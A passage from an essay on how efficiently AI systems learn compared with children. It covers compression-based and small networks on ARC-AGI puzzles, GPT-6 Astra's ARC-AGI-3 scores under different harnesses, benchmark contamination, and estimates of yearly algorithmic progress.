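Comparing word counts overstates a language model's disadvantage relative to a child. Children also get data from seeing, touching and moving things, and from other people's responses to them. Much of the model's text is about subjects and in languages that the child never learns.

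Training networks on as many words as a child hears allows a more direct comparison. The best of these networks come close to human competence in grammar, according to *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input*. However, *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* reports that even the most impressive entries to BabyLM, a competition for such networks, fail to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two. The competition also limits only the amount of text, not how many times a network may be trained on it. So a general training method can learn a surprising amount of grammar from as many words as a child hears, but nobody has yet used one to learn everything a child learns from them.

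The short length of a training program doesn't show how much of the trained model's ability came from the data. A program that trains a simple language model can fit in a few thousand lines, while a trillion words take up about six terabytes. That text includes instructions for arithmetic, programming and mathematical proof that people took thousands of years to work out. If the trained model can solve a quadratic equation, it may have discovered the method or learned it from text that repeats it many thousands of times. To tell which, we would have to train a model on text without the method and see whether it reinvents it, or test the model on rules that nobody had written down.

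### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles for the second kind of test. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule and needs only concepts that children acquire very early, such as objects and counting (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

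Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a system called CompressARC that learns each puzzle from scratch, with no other data. Their idea is close to Solomonoff's. Among programs that print all the known grids of a puzzle and anything at all in place of the missing one, the shortest should fill the gap in the most sensible way. Searching through programs would take far too long, so they search through the settings of a small neural network.

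The network has 76,000 parameters and turns a set of random numbers into a complete puzzle. To describe a particular puzzle with it, you have to specify how the input numbers differ from pure noise and which colours the network gets wrong. Training adjusts the parameters and the inputs to reduce the total number of bits this description takes. Errors in the missing grid aren't counted, so the network fills it in by whatever rule best describes the other grids.

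This total leaves out the parameters, which could hold more bits than a whole puzzle. The network's symmetry is the main thing preventing it from memorising the grids. It treats all colours alike, and does the same for rotated and reflected versions of a grid, so a fact about one particular colour has to enter through the input numbers, where it counts towards the total.

In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of a box depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left, right or centre. After 50 training steps, the network reproduced the lines. After 200, it filled the spaces between them with large patches of colour, and after 350, most boxes had the right colour. At the end, its input numbers contained little except the positions of the lines and a table that matched colours to directions, which is roughly how a person would describe the rule.

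CompressARC spends about 20 minutes on each puzzle with one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. It solved 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A standard image network trained under the same conditions solved 0.75% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. That network also lacked CompressARC's special symmetries, so the difference doesn't show how much of CompressARC's success comes from compression.

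CompressARC's ability to learn anything from two or three examples is remarkable, and it is evidence that preferring short descriptions is useful in practice. But Liao and Gu say they heavily engineered the architecture, studying the training puzzles to build in suitable operations, such as shifting a pattern by one pixel. CompressARC is simple and needs hardly any data, but people supplied much of its inductive bias, and it works only on coloured grids. It uses a modest amount of computation, but a brute-force search through rules, with no training, solved 40% of a different, private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

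Chollet and colleagues also describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, again without pretraining on other kinds of data. Small learners can therefore do fairly well on a narrow class of patterns, as suffix trees did on tiny games.

### A language model on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so trying every possible action scores poorly. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions on each level as its human baseline.

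ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and passes on only the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises it when it gets too long. The table gives scores and total costs for different amounts of reasoning.

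| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so Astra's 62.7% was a large advance. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did. It adds that with OpenAI's context management and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its own best standard score by 34 points.

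The Next Web's headline goes too far, though, because this kind of context management contains no information about the games. Astra works out the rules itself, and the harness determines how much of that work Astra can keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

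These models learn each game in context, so their record of the game so far must contain everything they learn about it. Solomonoff induction has unlimited time, so it could forget its calculations after every bit and repeat them from the data. A practical learner doesn't have time to do that, and no learner can recover deleted data. The ability to learn a game therefore depends on the parameters and a working memory together. People also keep their memories between moves, so OpenAI's setting matches the human test more closely. ARC Prize still believes that a future AI with human-level generality should succeed with the standard harness.

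With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. In a separate test that let Astra run its own code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one to predict the guards' patrols. Hanson emphasises specific tools like these, but Astra made them itself, as Byrnes and Sutton would expect from a general method.

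Astra is much less efficient in other respects. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra's cheapest run would cost about $17 a game even if spread over 1,000 games. That is about 26,000 times as much, although the price also covers hardware and other expenses. The model's fast learning within a game also depends on its earlier training.

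That training may have included similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's usual colour names for the numbers in a grid, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. They concluded that its training data probably contained many ARC puzzles, but they couldn't measure how much this helped. Keeping the test set hidden doesn't prevent this if developers can train on public puzzles that closely resemble the hidden ones.

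Even a perfect score without such help would measure only a limited kind of generality. If a learner solves all 120 puzzles drawn at random from a large pool, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 2.5% of the pool. But people invented the puzzles in the pool, and ARC-AGI-2 kept only those that at least two people had solved. A noisy-parity rule on 100 bits takes only about 100 bits to write down, but it would be excluded because nobody could solve it. The test therefore measures how well a learner's inductive bias matches ours. To measure generality over all short programs, we would have to draw the programs at random, and most of them would produce patterns that nobody cares about. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules, unlike much of the real world.

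### How quickly training methods improve

If a much more efficient learning algorithm exists, researchers may be approaching it gradually. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to the same level. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

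capability = k × ln(training computation) + b,

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the training method. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

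This estimate is very uncertain because small changes in k change it a lot. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of about 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models about 20. Ho and colleagues' full range is 1 to 50. When they track the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate is 9, with a range of 3 to 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6.

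*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms depend on the amount of computation. For large models, it estimates an improvement of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, or 2.3-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of about 350 of the 3,360. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the improvement could be as small as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over the same period.

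One change of architecture mattered a great deal, which is encouraging for people who believe in a simple core. But the change had much less effect at small scale, which fits Sutton's claim that the best methods benefit from more computing power. This result fits less well with Byrnes's prediction that a good algorithm would need only a single graphics card, although he expects that algorithm to be quite different from a transformer.

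If it continued, a sixfold yearly gain would make up the 800-fold difference between Grok 4's training and a human upbringing in less than four years, while a 2.3-fold yearly gain would take about eight. These figures are not forecasts, because the difference could be 8-fold or 80,000-fold and the gains may not continue. Ho and colleagues' measure of a method's quality also includes the choice of training data, so some of the progress may come from better text rather than a better learning algorithm.
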